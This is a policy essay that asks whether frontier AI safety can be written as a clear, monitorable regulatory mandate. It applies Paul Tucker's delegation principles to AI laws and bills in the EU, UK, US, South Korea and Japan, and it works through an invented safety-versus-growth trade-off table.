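# Can frontier AI safety be written as a single, clear and monitorable regulatory mandate?

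## What a regulator's mandate is, and what makes one clear and monitorable

A regulator's mandate is the set of purposes, objectives, powers and limits that a law or government gives to a public body, such as a central bank or a nuclear inspectorate. Governments are now writing mandates for bodies that will oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often identify these models by the computing power used to train them and the size of the developer. The main concern behind creating these bodies is catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will cause very large harm. Statutes define this risk by the number of casualties, the monetary value of the damage and a list of causes.

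Frontier models are hard to write a mandate for. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, observes that they can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs one task. They are also advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. Restraining such a model affects all of its uses, including the valuable ones, so legislators are tempted to make the same regulator responsible for growth or competitiveness too. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's approach, the first of which is that someone needs to define the harms and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

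Other countries are at a similar stage. In November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties", and developers will have to report security incidents and let independent evaluators examine their models. In the United States, the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, July 2026) argued that industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Penalties, reporting duties and evaluations are tools, and other parts of a mandate set out what the regulator has to achieve with them.

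### The parts of a mandate

The *Bank of England Act 1998* is a good example because its central provisions fit on half a page. Section 11 gives the Bank two objectives, or results it must bring about, in monetary policy. It must maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The words "subject to that" rank the two objectives, so the Bank may pursue growth only as far as price stability allows. Objectives ranked this way are called lexicographic, because a dictionary sorts words in a similar way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

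Nobody could tell from the phrase "price stability" alone whether inflation of 4 per cent counts as failure. So section 12 requires the Treasury to specify in writing, at least once every twelve months, what price stability consists of, and to publish the notice and lay it before Parliament. HM Treasury's *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (2004) defined it as inflation of 2 per cent at all times, measured by the twelve-month increase in the consumer price index. That number is the standard, the part of a mandate used to judge whether a body has met its objective. Parliament required an elected minister to set the standard rather than fixing it in the Act.

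Powers are the instruments the body may use, in this case mainly short-term interest rates. Limits apply to both the Bank and the politicians. The opening words of section 11, "in relation to monetary policy", confine the Bank to that field, and section 10 stops the Treasury from using its older power to give the Bank directions on monetary policy. Purpose is the general reason for having the body, which in this example is almost the same as the first objective.

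A safety regulator's mandate can be quite different. Section 67 of the *Energy Act 2013* gives the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear sites in Great Britain, five sets of purposes: nuclear safety, health and safety on nuclear sites, security, safeguards (compliance with the rules and treaties on nuclear material) and transport. Nuclear safety means protecting people against "risks of harm from ionising radiations" from those sites. The section lists activities this covers, such as design, operation and the storage of nuclear matter, but specifies no radiation dose or accident probability. Section 78 requires the ONR to do "whatever it considers appropriate" for its purposes, which leaves much of the standard to the ONR.

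Section 92 of the *Energy Act 2013* allows a minister to direct how the Office for Nuclear Regulation exercises its functions. The minister can direct how it regulates in a particular case only if exceptional circumstances of national security justify it. The minister must lay each direction before Parliament. If publishing a case-specific direction would harm national security, Parliament must still be told that the direction exists and when the minister gave it.

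A drafter could easily model an AI safety mandate on those of nuclear regulators, such as "to protect people against risks of catastrophic harm from frontier models." This would make clear which risks the mandate covers, but not how much risk is too much.

### Choosing goals and choosing instruments

Elected politicians can delegate to unelected officials the choice of a policy's goals, the choice of means, or both. The standard terms for this distinction come from Debelle and Fischer's 1994 paper, *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*. A central bank has goal independence when it may set the final goals of policy, for instance by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence when it may choose the means to its goals. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose contract with the government described its goals precisely, had instrument independence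 but not goal independence. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither, since the order fixes both the goal and the means.

Most policymakers came to favour the New Zealand arrangement, at least for monetary policy. Bernanke (2010), in *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, described a broad consensus that political authorities should set the goals of monetary policy and that central bankers should then pursue them free of political control. He was chairman of the US Federal Reserve at the time and so had a stake in the argument, but he did not extend it in full to bank supervision. He said that supervisors need protection from lobbying when they judge a particular institution, but that the kind and degree of independence that suits them probably differs from what suits monetary policy, and that there should be no "spillover" from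 one to the other. An AI regulator that examines individual companies and their models looks much more like a bank supervisor than a committee that sets interest rates.

The distinction also shows why a vague objective is a problem. Even though the legislature formally chose the goal, officials have to decide what its words require before they can pick an instrument, so they gain some goal independence whether or not anyone intended it. *Tucker, Paul*, the economist Ernst Baltensperger's 2018 review of the book discussed in the next part, makes this point, warning that vague or incoherent objectives may in effect leave the policymaker with unconstrained discretion.

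### Tucker's Principles for Delegation

In his book *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, who spent many years at the Bank of England, asks when a democracy may give power to an independent agency. He means an agency that controls its own instruments and that neither the executive nor the legislature can steer from day to day. In a 2018 lecture with the same title, he named three marks of such a body: control over its instruments, job security for its policymakers, and a budget that does not depend on an annual vote.

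Tucker argues that the need for expertise justifies an advisory body, but that giving experts the decision itself needs a further justification. This challenges the usual defence of these agencies, which is that their subjects are technical and politicians are not experts. Tucker accepts that expertise is necessary, but a government can get it by having a body of experts publish advice and leaving the decision to an elected politician. If the politician ignores the advice, everyone can see that. He repeats the argument in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review.

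For Tucker, that something further is credible commitment. Monetary policy is the textbook case, which Bernanke explains as follows. Politicians promise low inflation, but before an election they have a reason to overstimulate the economy, because the extra jobs are popular and the inflation comes later. Households and firms foresee this, expect higher prices and ask for higher wages, so the country ends up with more inflation and no lasting gain in output. Officials who do not face elections, and whose professional reputation depends on doing the job they were given, can keep the promise more easily.

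The same temptation exists in regulation. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a commentary that reprints Tucker's principles in full, quotes his example of politicians who let asset prices run up because it cheers voters and donors. A government that had promised strict AI safety rules might well waver in the same way when a domestic developer had a lucrative model ready to release. (The parallel is loose. Expectations feed directly into inflation, and they do not obviously feed into AI accidents.)

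Commitment cannot be the whole test either, as Tucker points out, because nearly every part of government has trouble keeping its promises. If that were sufficient, legislators could hand almost everything to bodies like the Federal Reserve, tax policy included. So he adds further conditions. There are seven delegation criteria in all, and five of them bear on whether frontier AI safety could be a mandate of this kind:

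1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences about it are reasonably stable, and it concerns a major social cost. Tucker's contrast is between financial crises, which nobody wants more of, and environmental policy, where the public is divided. AI safety seems to fall on both sides of that line. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, but people may differ a good deal on how much progress they would give up to make one less likely.
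3. There is a problem of committing credibly to a settled policy.
4. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power.
5. The legislature can oversee, through its committees, both how the agency does its job and whether the whole arrangement is working.

Another is that people confidently expect the instruments to work, with a community of experts outside the agency to judge them. This is hard for frontier AI to meet if the Commons committee is right about how far risk management has fallen behind. The last is that society can give officials enough esteem to make them care about their reputation for sticking to the goal.

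The criteria are for deciding whether to delegate, and a second list, the design precepts, covers how to do it. Under these precepts, legislators should state the regime's purpose, objectives, powers and boundaries, and rank the objectives if there are several. Tucker has separate rules for agencies with several missions. The objective, or the standard that goes with it, must be monitorable. Legislators must understand the objective, and the public must broadly be able to follow it. Any power for politicians to override the agency should be explicit in statute, and they should use it openly, which is roughly what section 92 does for the ONR.

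A mandate is monitorable if outsiders can tell, from available evidence and in time to act, whether the regulator is meeting its objective. Tucker insists on this because of the commitment argument, since reputation can hold officials to a goal only if other people can see whether they reached it. A precise objective also stops a government from changing policy simply by appointing new people to run the agency. In his view, many American statutes lack a precise, monitorable objective. He cites the Federal Communications Commission's duty to act in "the public convenience, interest, or necessity" and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) duty to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety".

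Getting the evidence in time to act matters as much as the evidence itself. Bank supervisors have long insisted that they cannot publish the condition of the banks they watch, so legislators cannot hold supervisors to account until a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime.

### How far the test reaches

These principles are one view of what democracies ought to do. Many existing regulators do not meet them, and some scholars think regulators may legitimately balance several aims. Baltensperger found the principles convincing but warned that applying them is harder, and probably more controversial, than writing them down.

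The test is also strictest for agencies that politicians cannot steer. Tucker treats the EPA differently from the Federal Reserve because the president has day-to-day leverage over the EPA, which gives its decisions some democratic legitimacy. He places bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission between the two, because Congress has influence over it through its annual budget. Many AI bodies sit inside ministries, where a minister can redirect them and answer for the result. Tucker concludes that a field that cannot satisfy his principles should stay under political control, which he calls "sensible". A poor score for AI safety would therefore be a reason to leave the power with politicians, and would not weaken the case for regulating AI.

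A clear mandate is also useful in a ministry, for reasons that don't depend on how independent the regulator is. *Mandate Clarity*, an entry in the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, an online reference work for regulators, lists the problems that an unclear mandate causes: public bodies duplicate each other's work, companies break rules they did not understand, and everyone waits for an authoritative interpretation of ambiguous wording. The OECD's *Best Practice Principles for the Governance of Regulators* lists role clarity first.

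### Four questions to ask of any mandate

Tucker's criteria and precepts reduce to four questions that one can put to any AI law or bill, whatever sort of body it creates.

1. Is there one objective, or a ranked set? This is the precept on ranking. Two objectives of equal standing leave the officials to decide which gives way.
2. Is its meaning fixed? The goal has to be specific, and legislators and the public have to understand it. The law may fix the meaning itself or, as with the inflation target, oblige an elected minister to do so.
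3. Can outsiders check it? This combines the precept on monitoring with the criterion on legislative oversight, since a committee cannot oversee what it cannot observe.
4. Has the law settled the main trade-offs? This comes from the criteria on stable preferences and on big choices. A political trade-off is a choice between aims or groups that evidence cannot settle because people weigh the aims differently, and Tucker wants elected politicians to make the large ones.

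A mandate can do well on one question and badly on another. The ONR's nuclear safety purpose is a single aim that doesn't include promoting nuclear power, but section 68 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The Bank of England's monetary mandate easily passes the first three questions and passes the fourth with some discretion left to officials. It ranks price stability above growth, but, as Debelle and Fischer observed of central banks in general, officials facing a burst of inflation still have to choose how fast to bring it down, and doing so faster reduces output more. If the inflation target leaves that much to officials, it would be unreasonable to expect an AI law to settle every trade-off in advance, so the fourth question covers only the main ones.

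## The objectives that laws and bills give to AI bodies

Most mandates governments have written for AI bodies do badly on the first of those four questions. They list several aims, give them equal standing and contain no rule for choosing between them. Most bodies with a single aim have no power over developers. A few texts combine a single aim with real power, but no legislature has passed any of them.

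Only parts of these texts are binding. An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for it. Courts may use a recital to interpret an article but not to override one. An American bill has a long title, and the committee that handles it usually publishes a summary, which has no legal force. The more ambitious aims tend to appear in recitals, long titles and summaries. For example, recital 2 of the EU's AI Act (2024) includes the aim of making the Union "a leader in the uptake of trustworthy AI", but Article 1, which sets out the law's purpose, does not.

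The table compares five existing bodies with the Center that H.R. 9363, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create. South Korea's entry comes from its AI framework act, in force since January 2026, and Japan's from the AI promotion law that its parliament passed in May 2025. The British and American institutes have no statute, so their entries come from government announcements.

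| Body | Legal basis | Objectives | Ranking | Powers | Who can change the objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act | A working internal market; uptake of trustworthy AI; a high level of protection for health, safety and rights; innovation | None stated | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, fine developers | European Parliament and Council |
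| UK AI Security Institute | None; part of a ministry | Understanding serious AI risks with security implications | Not needed | Research, and testing by agreement | Ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; part of the Commerce Department | Evaluating national security risks; voluntary standards; American innovation | None stated | Testing by agreement | Commerce Secretary |
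| Center in H.R. 9363 | Bill, not enacted | Measuring risks; exchange of information; US leadership | None stated | Testing by agreement; no regulatory power | Congress |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | AI framework act | Rights and dignity; quality of life; national competitiveness | None stated | Investigate, order corrections, impose small fines | National Assembly |
| Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters | AI promotion law | Better lives; sound growth of the economy | None stated | Plans, guidance and advice | Diet |

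### The EU, South Korea and Japan

Article 1 of the AI Act says the law's purpose includes "ensuring" a high level of protection and "supporting" innovation. "Ensuring" is the stronger verb, so a lawyer could argue that protection comes first. I doubt this argument has much effect in practice, because "high" is not quantified, and an official who prefers a lighter rule can claim that protection will still be high under it.

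The Commission supervises general-purpose models through the AI Office, which it set up in January 2024. The Commission has the strongest powers in the table. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Office also has promotional work, and the Commission gave it a unit for innovation and policy coordination as well as one for AI safety.

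South Korea's ministry likewise both promotes the AI industry and enforces the safety duties in the framework act, which apply to systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. Article 12 also lets the minister run an AI safety research institute, whose much narrower aim is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to maintain trust in AI. But the power to issue orders lies with the ministry, which also has to consider competitiveness.

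Japan's law is mainly about promoting AI, as its name suggests. The principles in Article 3 cite the risks of crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as reasons for transparency. The law has no penalties, and it creates a headquarters, led by the prime minister, that works through a national plan and guidance. Overall, the law arguably does rank its aims, with promotion first.

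### How the British and American institutes changed their names

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

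The new remit is narrower and easier to state than the old one, which is an improvement by Tucker's standards. It is also easy to undo, because Kyle changed it without a vote in Parliament and his successors could do the same. The announcement presented the change as a way to unleash growth, but no statute gives the Institute a duty to promote growth, or any other duty.

The American institute changed more. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and officials said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. The department's statement kept the task of evaluating national security risks and added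 that of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The centre therefore had to test companies' models while arguing abroad for lighter rules on the same companies.

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The firm expects the new Congress to ask how the centre's mission has changed.

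Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to put the centre into law, thinks that it has had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, despite its different names. MeriTalk quotes him as calling it "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, and he wants a "long-term mission" instead. This is close to Tucker's argument from commitment, because an objective cannot commit anyone to much if a minister can rewrite it in a press release.

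### What H.R. 9363 requires

Representative Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) in the U.S. House on 18 June 2026. A week later, the House Science Committee replaced the bill's whole text with a substitute, added three amendments and voted 29 to 0 to report the result, according to its summary of the session.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) creates a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Center must carry out three activities:

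1. Measure risks from AI systems, including risks to national security and economic security.
2. Support the exchange of information between the government and outside organisations, to help reduce those risks.
3. "Support activities to ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation.

The bill doesn't rank these activities, and strictly speaking they aren't objectives, since the Center could measure risks well while the risks grew. The bill also doesn't define "national security" or "economic security". If holding back a model makes American companies lose their lead over foreign ones, an official could call that a risk to economic security, so the first activity contains a conflict between caution and competitiveness.

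The closest thing to a safety objective is the director's duty to evaluate and improve security measures and "seek to reduce any risk of misuse" of the systems the bill covers. Misuse means a person doing harm with a model. The threats listed under this duty are mostly attacks on models, such as tampering, theft and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed adding "model misalignment" and "model sabotage", where the harm comes from the model's own behaviour. She withdrew her amendment, which also dealt with child safety.

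The amendments that passed moved the bill slightly in that direction without changing the three activities. George Whitesides's amendment added autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, to the risks that the Center may evaluate, though only "as considered practicable and appropriate". Bill Foster's amendment covers standards for testing systems that take self-directed actions, and another Foushee amendment covers testing that helps people understand how models work.

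The word "safety" does not appear in the substitute, and "innovation" appears only in names and titles. The committee's page on *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, however, describes a bill that secures AI systems "while supporting continued innovation" and promotes "trustworthy AI technologies". Leadership is the aim with the firmest place in the official wording. The long title of the introduced bill states only one aim, to ensure continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. The legislative tracker Congress Docket (2024) lists a similar bill from 2024 with almost the same title, except that it specifies evaluation of the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems.

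The binding text is weaker on leadership than the title. A draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) dated 16 June required the Center itself to "ensure continued leadership". The substitute only requires it to support activities that would do so. The change seems sensible because a small testing centre can't ensure that a country leads the world, but it also makes it harder to show that the Center has failed.

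The bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Developers submit models for evaluation by voluntary agreement. No federal, state or local government may use information that a developer shares with the Center to regulate the related activity, and the Center may not publish it without the developer's consent. This restriction on regulators is in tension with Obernolte's argument that the Center's evaluations help create a "regulatory toolbox" for them. They could still use the Center's methods, but not what it had learnt from a particular company.

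Each year the Commerce Secretary must send two congressional committees a report that includes "any goals, priorities, and metrics" for the Center's activities. This is the bill's closest equivalent to the Treasury's annual letter defining price stability, but it is much weaker, because officials choose the goals themselves and the word "any" suggests that they could comply without choosing one. The report must also compare the capabilities of American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and cover new capabilities that could affect national or economic security. No provision requires an estimate of how much risk there is or whether it has risen or fallen, so the committees would find it easier to see whether America was ahead than whether it was safer.

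Officials also decide which systems the mandate covers. Within 180 days of enactment, they must publish a definition of "covered" systems based on characteristics with national or economic security implications, and the director may update it. The Commerce Secretary appoints the director, and the bill sets no fixed term. The section expires after five years.

Money may limit the mandate as much as its wording does. When a body has several unranked aims and can afford only some of its work, its budget decisions end up ranking them. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice what the centre received in 2026, and lets it hire up to 15 technical experts under special pay rules. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the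 proposal because nobody yet knew the right figure. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre needed more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte then hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the package before the new, Democratic-led House meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. There was no sign of a floor vote by early December, and a bill that has not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced.

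The final wording could also differ from the committee's. Vedomosti gives the centre's budget as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Those figures come from the broader draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June, not from H.R. 9363. FedScoop covered the June draft in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### Other American texts

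President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for testing advanced models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, agencies must design a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. This designation is classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell which models the framework covers. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

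The White House also has a task force on super intelligence, which deals with companies that have signed a voluntary safety accord. It met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed that by the end of December each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and that by the end of January each would have minimum standards for internal controls. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these promises are monitorable in a narrow sense. But the promises are the companies' and don't give the task force an objective that Congress or the public could hold it to.

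The proposals in Congress with the clearest aims are outside the H.R. 9363 package. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely serious AI incidents are, including loss of control over a system. The department would then propose a permanent form of oversight to Congress. The programme would have no duty to promote the industry. It would be an advisory body in Tucker's sense, leaving elected politicians to decide how much risk to accept, except that developers would have to take part or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

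Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October 2026. It isn't a bill, and its six principles also cover children, workers and international cooperation. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) describes a narrower proposal for frontier models, in which NIST would write "clear, transparent, measurable" standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. These would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, and systems that improve themselves or escape from secure testing environments.

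Even so, a second aim appears again in the passage on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Standards for these models should reduce catastrophic misuse and also give developers the guidance "necessary to accelerate U.S. leadership" in open-source AI. Cantwell believes that America can lead by building safer systems, and that the two aims therefore support each other. This may often be true, but a mandate needs a rule for cases where they conflict.

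The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill that two House members introduced in November 2026, shows how simple a mandate can be when a body has little power. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, find their causes and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The board could not regulate anyone or assign legal liability. Finding out what happened is a single aim that nearly everyone shares, and legislators can ask for it without first agreeing on how much risk to accept.

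The new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, will probably return to all of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that would put safety duties on developers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

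### International bodies

The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members must produce an annual report that summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a trade-off but not recommend how to settle it. Opportunities and risks have equal standing in the panel's terms of reference. This does little harm, because the panel makes no decisions that require choosing between them.

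China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. Chinese officials said it would aim to deepen cooperation on innovation, spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and coordinate governance so that AI is used for good. Safety falls under the third aim, and the proposal did not rank the three. A body with this mandate could reasonably spend most of its effort on development, and many governments would want it to.

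The other extreme is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Its only aim is the one in its title, which it turns into a limit on the computation used in training. Countries would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor smaller ones above a lower threshold. An inspector could tell whether somebody had broken the rule if AI chips were monitored well enough.

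Of all these texts, the treaty does best on the four questions, but it settles the main trade-off in a way many people would not accept. For as long as the ban lasts, it gives up whatever benefits larger models would bring. The word "premature" also leaves for later the hardest judgement, which is when it would be safe to continue.

### Who decides when a release should wait

Suppose an American developer is about to release a model, and government testers find that it can break into well-defended computer networks without help. Waiting two months would give the owners of those networks time to fix their software, but a Chinese developer expects to release a similar model in six weeks. Safety and security at home are reasons to wait, while competitiveness is a reason to release now. National security could be a reason for either, because the model is dangerous but falling behind a rival may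 be too.

Under H.R. 9363 the Center could do very little about this. It would have measured the risk, as its first activity requires, and it could share some of what it found. But its third activity would give officials a reason to stay quiet, and no provision would establish which consideration was more important. The director can send recommendations straight to the National Security Council, so the conflict would probably show in what the director chose to recommend. The developer would still make the decision. The same is true under the June executive order, where a developer would offer at most 30 days of access, and in Britain, where the AI Security Institute can currently only test and advise.

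The European Commission could act under Article 93 of the AI Act, which allows it to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Officials would have to decide what is appropriate using Article 1, whose aims include both protection and innovation. Defenders of this approach can fairly reply that no legislature could have foreseen these particular facts, and that officials ought to weigh details such as the six weeks and the two months. South Korea's ministry has less discretion, because its orders are for correcting breaches of the country's AI law, and a developer may have complied with every duty and still have a dangerous model.

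The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a developer to take part in the testing programme before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass. A developer that had handed over everything the department wanted could release the model, and Congress would have better information in future.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026, comes much closer to a ranking. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government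 missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without them.

The deadline largely substitutes for a ranking of objectives. Security takes priority for up to 60 days, after which the developer can go ahead even if the government hasn't finished its review. In the example, the NSA could use all 60 days and the Chinese model would come out first, an outcome the bill in effect allows. The bill doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the agency recommends a change, so agency officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

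Cantwell's framework has the firmest rule. Developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the federal standards, and no deadline lets them release it without that confirmation. The Chinese release date would be irrelevant to the auditor, but NIST might consider it when writing the standards, because stricter standards mean longer delays and the framework calls for "proportionate" safeguards without specifying what they should be proportionate to.

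## How several objectives leave choices to the regulator

Two objectives conflict only when a regulator must give up some of one to get more of the other. If the existing rules are badly designed, the regulator can improve both. Suppose a country makes every AI developer fill in the same long form, whatever its model can do, and inspectors spend so much time on the forms that they rarely test the most dangerous models. The regulator could exempt the harmless models and have inspectors test the dangerous ones instead. This would make the country safer and save most developers money.

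Improvements like this eventually run out. The rules are then at the efficient limit, where safety and growth can each be increased only by reducing the other. The invented figures below show both situations. Each row is a set of rules a regulator could adopt, with the annual chance of a catastrophe and the annual economic benefits of frontier models.

| Rules | Annual risk of catastrophe | Annual benefits |
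|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 4 in 10,000 | $30bn |
| Rule A | 3 in 10,000 | $60bn |
| Rule B | 1 in 10,000 | $40bn |
| Rule C | 0.5 in 10,000 | $10bn |

Replacing the present rules with A or B would make the country both safer and richer, so nobody who cares about either aim should object. But A, B and C are all at the efficient limit, so choosing a safer one means giving up some wealth. Moving from A to B cuts the risk by 2 in 10,000 and costs $20bn, or $10bn for each 1 in 10,000. Moving from B to C cuts it by another 0.5 in 10,000 and costs $30bn, or $60bn for each 1 in 10,000. The second move costs more per unit of risk because the regulator has already taken the cheapest precautions.

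### The argument from trust

Supporters of AI safety laws often argue that safety builds the trust that adoption depends on, so the two aims don't really conflict. The EU's phrase "trustworthy AI" reflects this idea, as does Senator Cantwell's view that America can lead by building safer systems. The argument is plausible for a country that still has the present rules. Hospitals and banks that wouldn't buy an untested model might buy a properly tested one, which could partly explain why benefits are higher under rule B.

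However, the benefits column already includes those extra customers. If moving from A to B attracted enough of them to more than offset the other benefits lost, B would have higher benefits than A, and A would not be at the efficient limit. Trust can therefore put the limit at a safer point than a regulator might have guessed, but it does not remove the limit.

Trust also matters less for rare catastrophes than for everyday faults, because customers can't tell from experience whether the annual risk is 3 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000. A catastrophe would certainly destroy trust. Suppose that it wiped out ten years of rule A's benefits, or $600bn. Rule B makes that loss less likely by 2 in 10,000 a year, which is worth $120 million a year on average, and it costs $20bn a year. So anyone who prefers B must do so mainly because a catastrophe would be terrible in itself. (Smaller accidents are much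 more common, and a rule that prevented those might well earn back its cost through trust.)

### The missing weight

To choose between the three rules, the regulator needs a weight, which is how much a reduction in risk is worth compared with economic benefits. If *v* is the value, in billions of dollars, of avoiding each 1 in 10,000 of annual risk, then the benefits minus the cost of the remaining risk are 60 − 3*v* for rule A, 40 − *v* for rule B and 10 − 0.5*v* for rule C. Rule A is best if *v* is below 10, B if it is between 10 and 60, and C if it is above 60. These cut-offs are the two prices worked out from the table, because a regulator should keep buying safety while its price is below *v*.

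Valuing a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at $10bn means valuing the catastrophe itself at $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. At $60bn, the implied loss is $600 trillion. An official who pictures a very bad industrial accident would put the loss far below $100 trillion and choose A. One who pictures the end of civilisation could easily put it above $600 trillion and choose C. The two could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the rule, so the trade-off is political.

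A statute that lists safety and growth as objectives without weighting them permits all three rules. It excludes only wasteful options, such as keeping the present rules. A new head of the agency could replace A with C, at a cost of $50bn a year, without a vote by legislators. The US Federal Housing Finance Agency is an existing example, cited in The American Interest's review of Tucker's book. Its duties are to extend home ownership, minimise downside risks and protect financial stability. According to the review, Congress moved the tension between these goals elsewhere by delegating them, but did not resolve it.

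The weight a regulator gives to an objective can decide a case. *Socially Responsible Agencies*, by the economist Tirole (2023), describes how the Dutch competition authority ruled against an agreement to close coal-fired power stations. Closing them would have cost Dutch consumers an extra €75 million a year. The authority thought that emissions wouldn't fall, because the number of permits in the European trading system would stay the same. It also calculated that if emissions did fall, the benefit would be worth €30 million. Had it valued the reduction more than two and a half times as highly, that calculation would have favoured closure. Tirole concludes that an agency making such decisions needs somebody to give it a carbon price.

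Legislatures rarely specify how much weight an agency should give each of its goals. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that an agency with explicit weights on all its goals would be as workable as a firm told to maximise profit. But many results are hard to measure, and the right weights are hard to write down. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and what is reasonable depends on the available technology, unemployment, atmospheric conditions and other factors.

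Defenders of discretion can argue from this that officials who know the current facts should make the decision. I think that is right about much of the table, because an official can update the cost of rule B each year. The argument is less convincing for *v*, which depends mostly on what people care about. Legislators also have a political reason to leave *v* out of the law, because voting for a figure would mean publicly putting a price on a catastrophe.

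### A ranking needs a sufficient level

A regulator that ranked safety strictly above growth might not need a price, but it would always have to choose rule C, because C leaves the least risk. If a rule D left a risk of 0.49 in 10,000 and destroyed every dollar of benefit, the regulator would have to choose D instead. Growth would matter only when two rules left exactly the same risk. Ranking growth first is just as extreme and always leads to rule A.

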